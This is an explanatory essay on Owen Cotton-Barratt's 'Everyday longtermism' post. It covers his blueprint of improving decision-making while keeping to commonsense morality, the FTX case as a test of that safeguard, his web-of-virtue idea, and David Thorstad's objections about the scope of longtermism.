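# Everyday longtermism: Owen Cotton-Barratt on long-term values in ordinary decisions

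## What question did Cotton-Barratt ask, and why?

Everyday longtermism is guidance for ordinary situations that tends to produce good long-term results when people follow it. The phrase comes from a post that Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 January 2021. He asked, "What does longtermism recommend doing in all sorts of everyday situations?" He was more confident in the question than in his tentative answer, which was that people should try to improve decision-making wherever they are, with more effort where the decisions matter more, and should keep to commonsense morality while doing so.

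Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Its advice has mostly concerned which career to choose and where to give money. Longtermism developed within the movement, and the word dates from 2017, according to *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet*, a later post on the same forum. Broadly, it is the view that the very long-term effects of our actions should weigh heavily in what we do now. Most people choose a career only a handful of times in their lives and give to charity a few times a year. Cotton-Barratt asked how longtermism applies to the ordinary decisions they make the rest of the time.

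### Which decisions does longtermism cover?

Versions of longtermism differ in how much weight they give the distant future and in how many decisions they apply to. In *Blueprints (& lenses) for longtermist decision-making*, Cotton-Barratt (2020) defined longtermism as the view that very long-term effects should be "a significant part of our decisions about what to do today". This definition allows nearer effects to outweigh distant ones, but it doesn't exempt any kind of decision.

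Strong longtermism is the view that long-term effects are the most important consideration. In the January post, Cotton-Barratt took it to mean that the right thing to do is to "make all decisions according to long-term effects". *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the standard defence of the view by Greaves and MacAskill, made a narrower claim. The September 2019 version, which was current when he wrote, applied the claim to "a wide class of decision situations". Greaves and MacAskill then revised the definition, as the Global Priorities Institute (2021), which published the paper, announced that August.

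Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, narrow the thesis to "the most important decision situations facing agents today". They have in mind a society deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, an individual deciding the same thing, and an individual choosing a career. In those situations, they hold that every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They count the far future as beginning at some surprisingly distant point, say 100 years after the decision. Strong longtermism in this sense would be true even if neither condition held for any other decision.

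A person could therefore accept the whole 2021 thesis and still choose breakfast as before. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) later named two versions of longtermism in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Minimal longtermism is the view that a few key decision-makers, namely philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers, should direct many more resources to the risk that new technology destroys humanity's future. Expansive longtermism is the view that possible effects on the far future determine how options compare in nearly all decisions that nearly everyone faces. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument establishes only the minimal version. The philosopher David Thorstad has also argued that longtermism may be true of fewer decisions than people commonly suppose.

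Cotton-Barratt's question depends on a wider view than the minimal one, though a narrower one than "all decisions" might suggest. A reader asked him what was distinctively longtermist about his suggestions, since most of them would suit any altruist. He replied that he was relying on the idea that an action's indirect effects, fifty or more years out, matter more in expectation than the effects one can observe directly. He did not need to assume an astronomically large future. If the indirect effects were very small, he said, the best everyday actions might be saving money, or raising it for charities with a strong record.

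### Blueprints, proxy goals and lenses

Even the mild definition is hard to use. We can see the past imperfectly, but Cotton-Barratt described the future as "closer to a fog bank of uncertainty", and nobody can work out how a given choice will affect the world in several centuries. Philosophers call this the problem of cluelessness. Anyone who still wants to act on longtermist grounds has to use heuristics, rules simple enough for a person to apply in the time available. People would form such rules anyway, each alone and without stating them. Cotton-Barratt preferred to discuss them openly, and he proposed some vocabulary for doing so.

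A blueprint is a set of principles for choosing between actions, written for people with limited time and foresight. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples is to maximise donations to a particular list of vetted charities. Blueprints often contain proxy goals, which are nearer, visible aims that people pursue because reaching them should help the distant future. One that he suggested is "intellectual progress made on AI alignment by 2040", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. A blueprint can also include rules that don't mention outcomes, such as "be considerate".

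A proxy goal can be set only as far ahead as people can trace cause and effect. A commenter who worked on policy wanted the world in 30 years to be in the best possible state to face whatever came next. Cotton-Barratt liked this but tended to think in terms of 50 years. He could picture a critical technology arriving in 40 years, built by people whose professors are students making career decisions today. At 60 years, the chain of cause and effect felt too tenuous to him.

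A lens is a perspective for judging how good a blueprint is. To apply the timeless lens, one asks whether the blueprint would have been good 50, 150 or 500 years ago, and whether it would still be good if almost all of society tried to follow it. One of Cotton-Barratt's sample blueprints is to form accurate views about the future and then take whatever action those views favour. Greaves and MacAskill, for a different purpose, imagine would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have had no notion of the value of science and might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. A medieval reader who sincerely followed Cotton-Barratt's blueprint could have done the same. The blueprint needs at least a second rule to limit the damage when the forecast is wrong.

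Cotton-Barratt gives a partly practical answer to the worry that moving from choosing actions to choosing blueprints, and then to choosing lenses, only shifts the difficulty up a level. The best blueprint varies less from person to person than the best action does, so many people can share the work of finding it, and they can put most trust in a blueprint that looks good through several lenses. He offered only an impression about how to choose the lenses, which was that the problem seems to get a bit easier at each step up. He also conceded that some of his lenses, such as asking whether a blueprint reduces the risk of extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster, look very like proxy goals.

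The same commenter also complained, more bluntly, that hardly any longtermists were making decisions that required a blueprint. Four days later, Cotton-Barratt published his post on everyday longtermism, which is about decisions that everyone makes.

### The gap in strong longtermism

One of Cotton-Barratt's two central reasons for asking the question was that strong longtermism, if it applies to every decision, gives no clear guidance on most of them. The usual case for it compares ways to spend money or a career, such as malaria nets and AI safety research. Few decisions are like that. In Greaves and Tarsney's example, a person at breakfast is choosing between Cheerios and peanut butter toast, and negotiating a nuclear arms treaty is not an option. If every decision should depend on long-term effects, so should this one, but it is very unclear what that would mean.

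This lack of guidance is more worrying where ordinary morality already has an answer. People keep promises and tell the truth for reasons that have little to do with the long-term future. Someone who comes to believe that only long-term effects count might conclude, at first glance, that those reasons no longer apply. Cotton-Barratt thought this could leave "dangerous gaps". He wanted to know whether concern for the long term can justify the familiar intuitions, or whether something else should replace them.

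This reason depends more than his others on the choice of definition. The 2021 definition leaves both the toast and the promise outside the thesis, so there is no gap to fill. But people pick up a view from summaries as much as from its formal statement. The forum post *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* describes the 2019 definition as being about "most of the choices (or, most of the most important choices)" we face, and whether the thesis covers everyday life depends on which of those two phrases a reader adopts. A reader who adopts the wider one faces Cotton-Barratt's problem, whatever Greaves and MacAskill intended.

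### Practice and the spread of ideas

His other central reason was about how longtermism might win and keep supporters. People who meet such a broad idea will ask what it means for their daily lives, and what the world would look like if everybody adopted it. Cotton-Barratt also thought that a philosophy meant to guide action has an advantage if its followers get many chances to practise it, can see whether others are living by it, and come to think of themselves as people who do. A career change every ten years gives little practice. But the everyday version has to exercise the same kind of judgement that the large decisions call for, and not be a token activity. He found it plausible that longtermism would reach millions or tens of millions of supporters within one to three decades, in which case a lack of advice for them could become an important bottleneck.

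Cotton-Barratt published a companion post on the same day, "Good altruistic decision-making as a deep basin of attraction in meme-space". In mathematics, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends, and its basin is the set of starting points from which the system gets there. "Meme" has its older sense of an idea that people copy from one another. Many belief systems include an instruction to spread them, and in some it is a separate addition that later believers can drop. Cotton-Barratt argued that in good altruistic decision-making it follows from the rest. Someone who wants to do good and reflects on how they decide will notice that the world would go better if more people decided this way, and so has a reason to encourage it. If they also care about the truth, they will notice that false beliefs lead to bad choices, and so have a reason to correct them, including false beliefs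 about what does good. He concluded that supporters should hold on to altruism, truth-seeking and self-awareness together, even when it would be convenient to drop one. He presented this as a model that he had done little to check against the evidence.

A commenter argued that the major religions are rival attractors, and that they have spread far more successfully than truth-seeking altruism, which has also been around for millennia. The commenter then suggested that truth-seeking altruism may have done even better, but that nobody recognises it as one tradition because it keeps changing. That is hard to test, since almost any success could count in favour of a tradition with no fixed content. Cotton-Barratt did not rely on this suggestion in his reply. He said he had never claimed that truth-seeking altruism was the strongest attractor, only that it had particular strengths, and that many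 people already have altruistic preferences.

Another reader raised a doubt that seems harder to answer. This reader argued that science spreads largely because people can immediately see that it is useful. A child can make a baking soda volcano, and an undergraduate can repeat a famous experiment and get the same result, yet scientific habits still take hold mainly in people with training. Cotton-Barratt agreed that visible usefulness is an even better property than the one he had described. Longtermism has very little of it, because nobody alive today will see how today's decisions turned out for the year 2300. Everyday practice can make longtermists' conduct visible, and good conduct may attract people, but it can't immediately show them that longtermism works.

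### Opportunities too small to search for

Cotton-Barratt added a reason that he called more speculative. Opportunities to do good differ in leverage, meaning how much good each unit of effort achieves, and in scale, meaning how much effort they can usefully absorb. If many people are looking for the best ways to help, they will find and use up the large, high-leverage opportunities. Small high-leverage ones may be left, because no single one is worth searching for.

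As an invented example, suppose an hour of ordinary charitable work does 5 units of good, and a professional needs 40 hours to find any better opportunity. Searching means giving up the 200 units of good that ordinary work would have done in that time.

- A large opportunity absorbs 10,000 hours at 10 units an hour. Taking it up gains 50,000 units over ordinary work, so the professional searches for it, and before long others have filled it.
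- A small opportunity absorbs 2 hours at 50 units an hour. Taking it up gains only 90 units over ordinary work, which does not cover the search, so the professional leaves it alone.

Suppose the small opportunity is that a school board is about to appoint a head teacher without checking references. A member of the board is already there, so she doesn't have to spend time looking for the opportunity. Two hours of her time would do 100 units of good, compared with 10 from ordinary work. She only needs a way to recognise the opportunity when it comes up, which a good everyday blueprint would give her.

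Recognition is also the weakest part of the argument. If she spends two hours on each of ten false alarms, she gives up 100 units of ordinary good, which cancels the gain. Cotton-Barratt said that the picture was oversimplified. It is unclear how thoroughly altruists have searched even among the large opportunities, and nobody knows how leverage was distributed to begin with. He claimed only that the effect might operate to some degree, and that this was reason enough to want decent guidance for everyday decisions.

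### Patient and urgent longtermism

How much any of this matters depends on when critical junctures come. A critical juncture is a situation that could turn out in more than one way and whose outcome alters the course of the future. Urgent longtermism is the view that such junctures will come within the next few decades, while patient longtermism is the view that there will be none until after this century. Cotton-Barratt had used the terms in roughly these senses three weeks earlier, in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020), where he argued against readers who took patient longtermism as a reason to save their money.

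He pointed out there that most longtermist spending is already a kind of investment, because it pays for research, career development and community-building in the hope of more resources later. Both camps might therefore well spend now but disagree about what to buy. Someone who expects a juncture soon will favour preparing for a particular danger, such as an engineered pandemic. Someone who expects none this century can wait for slow returns, which he put at perhaps tenfold in 20 years, a hundredfold in 40 and a thousandfold in 60. His candidates included better voting systems, education that leads people to take long-term welfare seriously, and stronger social norms against corruption. Teachers, voters and colleagues have a small influence on all of these, and he thought that all his reasons for wanting an everyday longtermism were stronger on the patient view.

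## What does the post advise people to do?

Cotton-Barratt's blueprint combines one proxy goal, improving decision-making, with commonsense morality. He said he would be surprised if this was totally the wrong direction, but thought he had very likely misjudged some details.

### Four tests for a proxy goal

He wanted a proxy goal for everyday life to pass four tests.

- It should be good for the long-term future in expectation, meaning on average across the ways things might turn out, with likelier outcomes counting for more.
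- It should be broad enough to bear on many kinds of decision.
- It should be robust. If people get the goal slightly wrong, or the world turns out slightly different, they should still be aiming at something good.
- It should be continuous with the goals that make sense in larger, more strategic choices.

Improving decision-making was the candidate Cotton-Barratt felt best about. He wanted decision-makers to aim at good things and be competent at achieving them, which he summarized as "We help decision-makers care for the right things, and make good choices." He didn't know exactly how to measure this, but he thought bigger improvements should count for more, as should improvements among people whose decisions matter more. He also wanted to spread the idea that good decision-making is important in itself.

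The goal's greatest strength is breadth, since almost everyone lives or works with people who make decisions and so can help them decide well. It also does well on continuity, since the same aim covers a parent helping a teenager choose a course and an adviser helping a health ministry plan for a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt argued that much existing longtermist work fits under it. Working to prevent a foreseeable threat to humanity's survival is plainly a good decision. He also counted spreading longtermist ideas as an improvement because most decision-makers give little thought to the distant future, though this improves their decisions only if longtermism is right.

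The long-term case for this advice is that, although nobody knows what problems people will face in 2100, wise and honest people will probably handle them better than foolish or corrupt ones. Cotton-Barratt developed this elsewhere into the idea of a "web of virtue", in which good qualities pass from person to person until they reach whoever makes the choices at a critical juncture.

The goal looks weakest on robustness. It would still make sense if the world changed, because good judgement is useful whether the next crisis is a pandemic, a war or something nobody has thought of, but it is less robust to mistakes about the goal itself. If a trainer teaches people to plan and negotiate but neglects what they are planning for, a fraudster who takes the course will do more harm than before. One reader similarly argued that making someone more intelligent can make things worse if their benevolence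 is below some threshold. Cotton-Barratt's wording rules this out in principle, because it includes caring for the right things. But skill is easier to teach and measure than good intentions, so people who set out to improve both may well end up improving only skill.

### The five examples

Cotton-Barratt illustrated the goal with five imaginary people. Alice is the only one for whom he explained how the benefit would arise, but what he intended with the others is fairly clear.

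- Alice votes for a candidate whose character she trusts, although she disagrees with some of the candidate's policies, and she encourages others to do the same. This should make it likelier that principled people hold power, and it gives everyone more reason to be of good character.
- Bob teaches in a primary school. He helps children to see themselves as moral actors and rewards clear thinking, so that they grow into adults with better aims and better reasoning.
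- Clara manages a team in the tech industry. She encourages it to "do things properly, and for the right reasons" instead of just chasing short-term results. This should improve her team's decisions, and she talks about it at conferences in the hope of influencing other teams.
- Diya is a science journalist who tries to show readers what people do and don't understand about how the future might go. Her readers should then make decisions with better information and a fairer sense of what is uncertain.
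- Elmo hosts dinner parties. He is curious about his guests' opinions, especially on how the world may change over the coming decades, and he pushes back warmly but firmly on anything that doesn't make sense to him. He hopes to improve how his guests reason. He occasionally explains why he thinks the long term matters, which may also change what they take into account.

Three of these people are doing their jobs and a fourth is voting, so the examples are less ordinary than the decisions the question was about. In a reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt wondered whether he should have looked for more everyday situations, such as going to the shops, meeting a partner's parents for the first time, or deciding how hard to work when feeling a bit unwell. He also thought the examples needed more detail about better and worse ways of doing each thing.

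Another reader gave an example with more of that detail. A recruiter wants to hire an applicant who doesn't meet the formal requirements. She trusts her own instinct about this person, but she pictures hundreds of other recruiters facing a similar choice. She wouldn't trust them to make the right exceptions, and she worries that their exceptions would put minority applicants at a disadvantage in ways that are hard to detect. So she follows the procedure. This example gives more guidance than Elmo's dinner party because the recruiter has a definite question to ask, and the answer can go against what she wanted to do.

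### Would a narrower goal be safer?

A commenter doubted that good decision-making was a safe goal. Voters who look for character may elect politicians who merely seem reliable instead of those with the best policies, and people who learn a few decision-making skills may become overconfident. The commenter preferred more definite goals, such as abolishing factory farming or promoting anti-racism, because people who adopt them are directly pursuing what matters and are less likely to pursue a misleading substitute. The commenter also argued that falling short of such a goal is always bad, whereas an imperfect attempt at good decision-making might do good, harm or neither.

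Alice's vote is the example most vulnerable to this objection. She can't observe a politician's character directly, only manner, reputation and record. If many voters reward the appearance of principle, ambitious candidates will work on appearing principled. Campaigners against factory farming can measure their progress more easily, by counting the animals, and halving the number would be worthwhile even if they got no further. The commenter is right that a narrow goal is more robust to mistakes about what one is aiming for.

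The goal of abolishing factory farming is less robust to changes in the world than the goal of making better decisions, because it would have had no use in 1700 and will have none once the last factory farm has closed. It is also less broad, since it bears on shopping, cooking and voting but doesn't help the recruiter with her applicant. Anti-racism is broader, since it applies to hiring, teaching and many conversations. Both goals extend naturally to law and national policy in their own fields, but working on either only partly prepares people to judge, say, how much to spend on preventing pandemics. Their long-term value is hard to compare with that of better decisions. Ending factory farming might permanently widen people's moral concern, or people might just switch to a cheaper substitute and think about animals as they did before.

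On balance, the broad goal passes more of the tests, but people need narrower steps to carry it out. A school board can make it a rule to always check references before appointing a head teacher, and anyone can see whether it does. Alice can ask whether a candidate kept earlier promises and admitted mistakes when doing so hurt them, which is harder to fake than a sincere manner. Cotton-Barratt's post contains few steps like these, so a person could follow his advice for years and have little idea whether it was working.

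### Why keep to commonsense morality?

The other half of the advice is to follow ordinary moral rules. Cotton-Barratt's examples were not misleading people, trying to be reliable and being considerate of what others need. Moral traditions agree fairly closely on how to treat people day to day, even though they disagree about much else, so the advice is less tied to one culture than it may sound. He gave three reasons for this advice.

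One reason, which he labelled speculative, concerns where commonsense morality came from. People copy some norms and abandon others, and over many generations this seems to have favoured norms that produce good outcomes for the societies that hold them. A longtermist wants norms that produce good outcomes for a much larger, future society. Ideally, people would find these in a similar way, by trying many kinds of behaviour, magically observing which turned out well in the long term, and encouraging those. Nobody can do this, but Cotton-Barratt expected that the results would largely agree with existing morality, because fair decisions help a society on either timescale, and selfishness and corruption hurt it.

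A reader connected this with work on cultural evolution. People often can't explain why an inherited practice works, so they copy all of it, including any parts that do nothing. The reader thought copying everything was probably best in most cases. This is a reason not to discard a moral rule just because its purpose isn't obvious.

The argument is much weaker for rules about whose interests count. A norm can spread because it helps one group by harming another, and respectable people in many societies accepted slavery for centuries. People who don't exist yet can't reward or punish anyone, so the process doesn't directly favour norms that protect them. A society that strips its forests may prosper for generations before its descendants suffer for it. The argument is stronger for honesty and reliability, since they help almost any group work together over almost any length of time.

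### The order in which people become strategic and virtuous

Another reason is that commonsense morality can guard against naive utilitarianism. A person who calculates the best outcome can easily overlook indirect harms, such as the loss of trust when others discover a lie. Someone who refuses to lie avoids that harm without having to foresee it.

Cotton-Barratt explained this with a diagram. He preferred to treat effective altruism and everyday morality as two separate dimensions, though he thought people often place them at opposite ends of a single line, where more of one means less of the other. Being strategic leads people to work where they have more leverage, which makes their effects larger, and being virtuous makes those effects more likely to be good. Some invented numbers for the good a person does each year show why the order matters.

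| | Not strategic | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Not virtuous | −1 | −10 |
| Virtuous | +1 | +10 |

Suppose two people start at −1 and end at +10, but each spends five years at the stage in between. In those years, the one who becomes virtuous first does 5 units of good, while the one who becomes strategic first does 50 units of harm. Some people will also never take the second step, and a movement should much prefer that they stop at +1 rather than at −10.

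Cotton-Barratt thought that society encourages people to be strategic far less than it encourages them to be virtuous. Longtermism can help to fill that gap, but a movement that taught only strategy would lead some of its followers to be strategic without being virtuous, which is the worst combination in the table. He therefore wanted longtermists to teach commonsense morality too. This adds little complexity to their message, because people already know most of it. However, the table makes virtue look more reliable than it is, since an honest person with great influence can still make a disastrous mistake.

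The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is an obvious test of this argument. It left customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruist causes. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he was a utilitarian who thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't fit into that framework (Weiss, *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, 2023). On her account, he was strategic and had discarded the safeguard. His motives are open to dispute. Will MacAskill, effective altruism's best-known advocate and a former adviser to FTX's charitable fund, leaned towards the view that white-collar criminals often fall into their crimes without meaning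 to (Axios, 2024). But he also wrote that even pure utilitarians have reason to respect "the wisdom enshrined in common-sense moral norms" and to distrust any argument that leads them far from it (MacAskill, *Personal reflections on FTX*, 2024). He was not discussing Cotton-Barratt's post, so applying the case to it is an inference. The case suggests that a safeguard is needed, but also that recommending one may not be enough. MacAskill said the movement had emphasised integrity and honesty "for years" (Daily Nous, *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, 2022), and if so, Bankman-Fried had probably met the advice before he committed fraud.

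### Commonsense morality as a signal

Cotton-Barratt's remaining reason concerns how longtermists look to other people. As longtermism grows, some people will examine its arguments, some will consider whether its recommendations make sense, and some will question the motives of those who promote it. Good conduct can reassure people who question those motives if it is a costly signal, meaning behaviour that is easy for people with good intentions and hard for people without them. Suppose a charity requires its treasurer to publish every expense. An honest treasurer loses an hour a month, but a dishonest one also loses whatever they would have stolen. Cotton-Barratt thought many parts of commonsense morality hinder this kind of corruption.

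A reader added that such signals could also prevent hostility towards longtermism, and could help longtermists cooperate with scientific or political groups when both sides would gain but each fears the other will let it down. Cotton-Barratt treated signalling only as a supporting reason for commonsense morality. If he had otherwise thought commonsense morality was a bad idea, its value as a signal probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

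A signal of this kind works only if it is hard to fake, and people can badly misjudge how hard it is. MacAskill had publicly praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla. He later explained that the car had "seemed like an honest signal of his giving plans". But driving a modest car is a very small sacrifice for a man whose wealth MacAskill put at $20 billion at the time. Stated beliefs are even easier to fake. When the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether his ethics had been "mostly a front", he agreed. Daily Nous found it plausible, as the commenter Eden Lin suggested, that the front was his professed belief that one shouldn't break commonsense prohibitions for the greater good. Cotton-Barratt was recommending that people follow the rules, not just endorse them, but outsiders often can't tell whether someone who endorses the rules also follows them.

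MacAskill drew two relevant lessons. He thought it would have helped a lot to know how badly FTX was governed, since it had no functional board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. He also thought that effective altruists should now follow commonsense norms more strictly than other people do. He compared this to driving at 30 miles an hour in a 30 zone when almost everyone else drives at 35. A reader replied that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60, that people who saw it should have stopped him, and that effective altruists should get better at enforcing the ordinary limit on one another. That seems the better remedy for a faked signal, because a dishonest person can follow norms strictly while others are watching but will find it harder to deceive colleagues who check the accounts.

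### Where commonsense morality is wrong

Cotton-Barratt treated commonsense morality as a good place to start because he thought it got many things basically right. He did not expect it to give exactly the right answers, so he wanted people to work out which parts they could "gently put down" and which new ideas they should add. He wanted them to consider departures slowly and carefully, and didn't say which parts they should drop.

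Common-sense morality needs an addition to account for scale. If one gift helped a hundred people and another, at the same cost, helped a thousand people just as much, most people would call both good without feeling that they had strong reason to choose the second. Common-sense morality also needs an addition to account for the interests of people who will live centuries from now.

The safeguard argument implies that adding a duty is usually less risky than dropping a prohibition. Someone who is wrong to give more to distant strangers than custom expects has probably wasted some money, while someone who is wrong to think a good cause justifies lying has harmed other people and given them a reason not to trust the next longtermist they meet. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described trying to live this way in a passage that one of Cotton-Barratt's readers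 quoted. Karnofsky aimed to do very well by ordinary standards of generosity and ethics, and added his more debatable aims on top. He would not steal money to give to the charities GiveWell recommends, or miss an important family event to save time for his work there.

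## Can ordinary choices predictably improve the distant future?

Cotton-Barratt's advice has long-term value only if better judgement in a classroom or at a dinner table leads to better decisions at the moments that shape the future. He explained how this might happen in a companion note on what he called the web of virtue. He didn't think he had "nailed what's going on here", but thought the main ideas were probably close to correct.

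### The web of virtue

He built the idea on five assumptions.

- Longtermism: most of what matters about our actions, in expectation, is their effect on the long-term future.
- Limited foresight: nobody can predict those effects precisely, but people can make reasonable guesses about the direction of some of them.
- Critical junctures: most of our expected impact passes through the outcomes of critical junctures.
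- Virtue as a predictor: given how little we know, the best available sign that a juncture will turn out well is that the people and institutions involved have certain good qualities.
- No hypocrisy: people distrust hypocrites, so anyone who wants others to adopt a quality should show it themselves.

Someone at a critical juncture should therefore show these qualities. Almost nobody is at one now, and most people never will be, but they can still encourage the qualities in people who might be, or in people who might influence those people, and so on. Everyone in this chain needs the qualities too, because hypocrites are unpersuasive. Cotton-Barratt concluded that most people should cultivate them in themselves and others, with somewhat more attention to those likely to be near a juncture. He guessed that junctures would mostly come with powerful new technologies, or in crises and struggles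 for power.

To work out which qualities matter, he asked how a juncture might go wrong. Nobody might foresee the bad outcome, or one engineer might foresee it but her managers don't listen. Curiosity, humility and legal protection for whistleblowers help in these cases. The people in charge might know the danger but care more about beating a rival, which is why he valued integrity and cooperativeness. Or they may lack the skill to prevent it. People far from the juncture can also help by producing knowledge for decision-makers to consult, which he compared to building lighthouses. Diya, the science journalist in his example, does this kind of work.

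The assumption about virtue is the least secure of the five. Cotton-Barratt adopted it because he had thought about the question for years without finding a better predictor. That is a reason to work with it, but not evidence that it is true. A commenter pointed him to a model from governance reform in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. Good character supplies motivation and perhaps some capability, but an honest engineer with no power to stop a launch lacks the opportunity. The assumption about critical junctures is easier to defend, since Cotton-Barratt allowed sceptics to widen the category until the assumption seemed true. But if every budget meeting counts as critical, the assumption no longer helps anyone decide where to focus.

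### From a teacher to an engineer

Suppose Bob, a primary school teacher, praises a nine-year-old girl for admitting a mistake. She keeps admitting her mistakes and becomes an engineer. Thirty-five years later, she finds a flaw in the air filters she designed for a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. She reports it, and the laboratory shuts down before any virus escapes.

This chain could break in several places. The habit may fade. A former teacher who commented on Cotton-Barratt's *Everyday longtermism* (2021) thought it was really hard to have a big, lasting effect on how pupils think or see themselves. The girl might have learned the same habit from her parents, in which case Bob changed nothing. Her managers might ignore her report, or a colleague might have found the flaw a week later. Her honesty could even do harm if it wins the laboratory enough trust to get approval for riskier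 experiments.

Very few pupils ever have a job like hers, but the argument could still hold, because even a tiny chance of preventing a pandemic can be worth a lot. The argument depends on how that small chance and the large stakes compare with the good that Bob does in his classroom this year.

### What would it take for the long term to dominate?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that long-term effects dominate far fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. He cites Cotton-Barratt's post as an example of applying longtermism even to the choice of dinner-table conversation. In a talk on an early draft, Thorstad said that Cotton-Barratt "really does mean all" when he writes that people should make all decisions by their long-term effects. This reading seems too strong, because Cotton-Barratt was summarising strong longtermism to ask what it could mean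 in practice. But Thorstad's objections also apply to weaker views.

Thorstad disputes the claim that the best option is often a swamping option, one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects, good or bad, of every available option. He grants that longtermists can make this case for the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects that the US Congress funded to look for dangerous asteroids. For $70 million, astronomers mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad supposes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and takes 10 trillion as a low estimate of the number of future lives. Counting only impacts in the next century, he puts the cost at $7 per expected life saved, compared with several thousand dollars per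 life saved through the best present-day charities.

These inputs give about 1,700 expected lives at $42,000 each, not $7, even if early warning always allowed humanity to survive. Thorstad seems to have left out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. On his lowest population estimate, then, the survey would not have been a swamping option. But Greaves and Tarsney give 10,000 trillion as a typical lower-end estimate, which reduces the cost to $42 per life, so his conclusion holds on most estimates.

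Thorstad's claims have become stronger over time. In the introduction to his draft of *The scope of longtermism* (2021), he wrote that the scope of longtermism "may be narrower" than many suppose and that "many" options have little expected long-term value. In the introduction to the version accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, he wrote "far narrower" and changed "many" to "most". He also now asks longtermists to show, case by case, why his objections don't apply. He added little new historical evidence, so the stronger wording mostly reflects a change in how he weighs the evidence he already had.

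### Do the effects last?

One of Thorstad's objections, rapid diminution, is that larger long-term effects may become unlikely so quickly that they add little to an option's expected value. Suppose the long-term effects of Elmo's dinner parties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of an effect bigger than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of affecting a billion lives is too small to matter.

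Thorstad doesn't claim that a bell curve always fits, and the expected number of lives saved depends heavily on whether it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob has a 1-in-100 chance of eventually saving 100 lives, which adds one life to his expected total. If saving ten times as many lives is always 100 times less likely, each further step adds a tenth as much as the last, and the total stays near 1.1. If it is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the chance of saving ten billion lives alone adds 256. The web of virtue depends on something like the second pattern, because nearly all of Bob's pupils will have no effect on a critical juncture and one might have an enormous effect.

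Thorstad's evidence comes from research on how long historical effects last. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked on a forum whether anyone had answered Thorstad. In the discussion that followed, the economist Philip Trammell objected that these cities might still be permanently about ten years behind where they would otherwise have been. Their return to the old population doesn't rule this out, but the comparison between more and less damaged areas is better evidence, since a permanent delay should show up there unless it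 is too small to detect.

The African slave trade may have reduced trust in the worst-hit regions to this day, which suggests that a change in social norms can persist for generations. But the slave trade enslaved millions of people, so it doesn't show that one teacher like Bob could cause such a lasting change. Thorstad similarly argued in the 2021 draft that even if a child cured of blindness grew up to run a large corporation, her region might have developed in much the same way without her.

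Bob's influence only has to last until his pupil reaches the juncture, though, rather than for centuries. If she then helps to prevent human extinction, the result could last as long as humanity does. The evidence from bombed cities is therefore a reason to doubt the early steps in this process, but it is of little use in predicting what would follow if they happened.

### Do good and bad effects cancel out?

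Thorstad's next objection is washing out, where an option's possible long-term benefits and harms largely cancel in expectation. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or that founder's main opponent. Elmo might get a guest interested in new technology, and she might become a careful regulator or start a reckless company.

Thorstad begins with a popular view about ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an option's long-term value should think a benefit and a harm of any given size equally likely, and weak evidence should move them only slightly from there. He gives a formula, based on work by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, for how far to trust a forecast. If the forecast is *s*, the expected value is *Ds*, where

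*D* = 1 / (1 + error variance / prior variance).

The prior variance measures how widely the true values might vary, and the error variance measures how unreliable the forecasts are. If the error variance is 99 times the prior variance, *D* is 0.01, so a forecast that Bob's lessons will save 1,000 lives is reduced to an expected ten.

Thorstad gives reasons to think long-range forecasting errors are large. Only a few studies have checked forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed. He knows of none that checked forecasts over centuries outside a few scientific fields. Most professional forecasters refuse to look that far ahead. The value of the future also depends on health, education, population and much else, so it is harder to predict than any one of these. Asteroid detection avoids most of these problems because astronomers can predict orbits well and the benefit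 depends mainly on whether humanity's survival would be good.

However, the formula shrinks a forecast without reversing it. Bob doesn't need to know what his pupils will face if people with good aims and sound judgement tend to handle most things better. Greaves and Tarsney also think better education and moral character would presumably reduce the risks from new technology, although they are less sure by how much. This seems a good reply to washing out as long as people have the good qualities together, since determination alone could help an engineer either to close a dangerous laboratory or to keep it open.

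People who mean well and are well placed to influence the future may still fail to improve it. Thorstad's latest version gives the example of OpenAI, in which effective altruists invested at least $30 million in the hope of making the AI industry more careful. Longtermists on its board lost their seats after a dispute in late 2023, and Thorstad thinks the money may have helped to fund dangerous systems. These board members couldn't control the outcome, even though they were much closer to a possible critical juncture than Elmo's guests are.

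### Can people recognise the choices that matter?

The remaining objection is option unawareness. In Thorstad's example, attackers are chasing you down an alley, and you wonder whether to turn left, turn right or fight. You could also break a weak pipe and spray them with steam, but this doesn't occur to you. Many decision theorists would say you don't act wrongly by missing it, because rational choice is among the options you are aware of.

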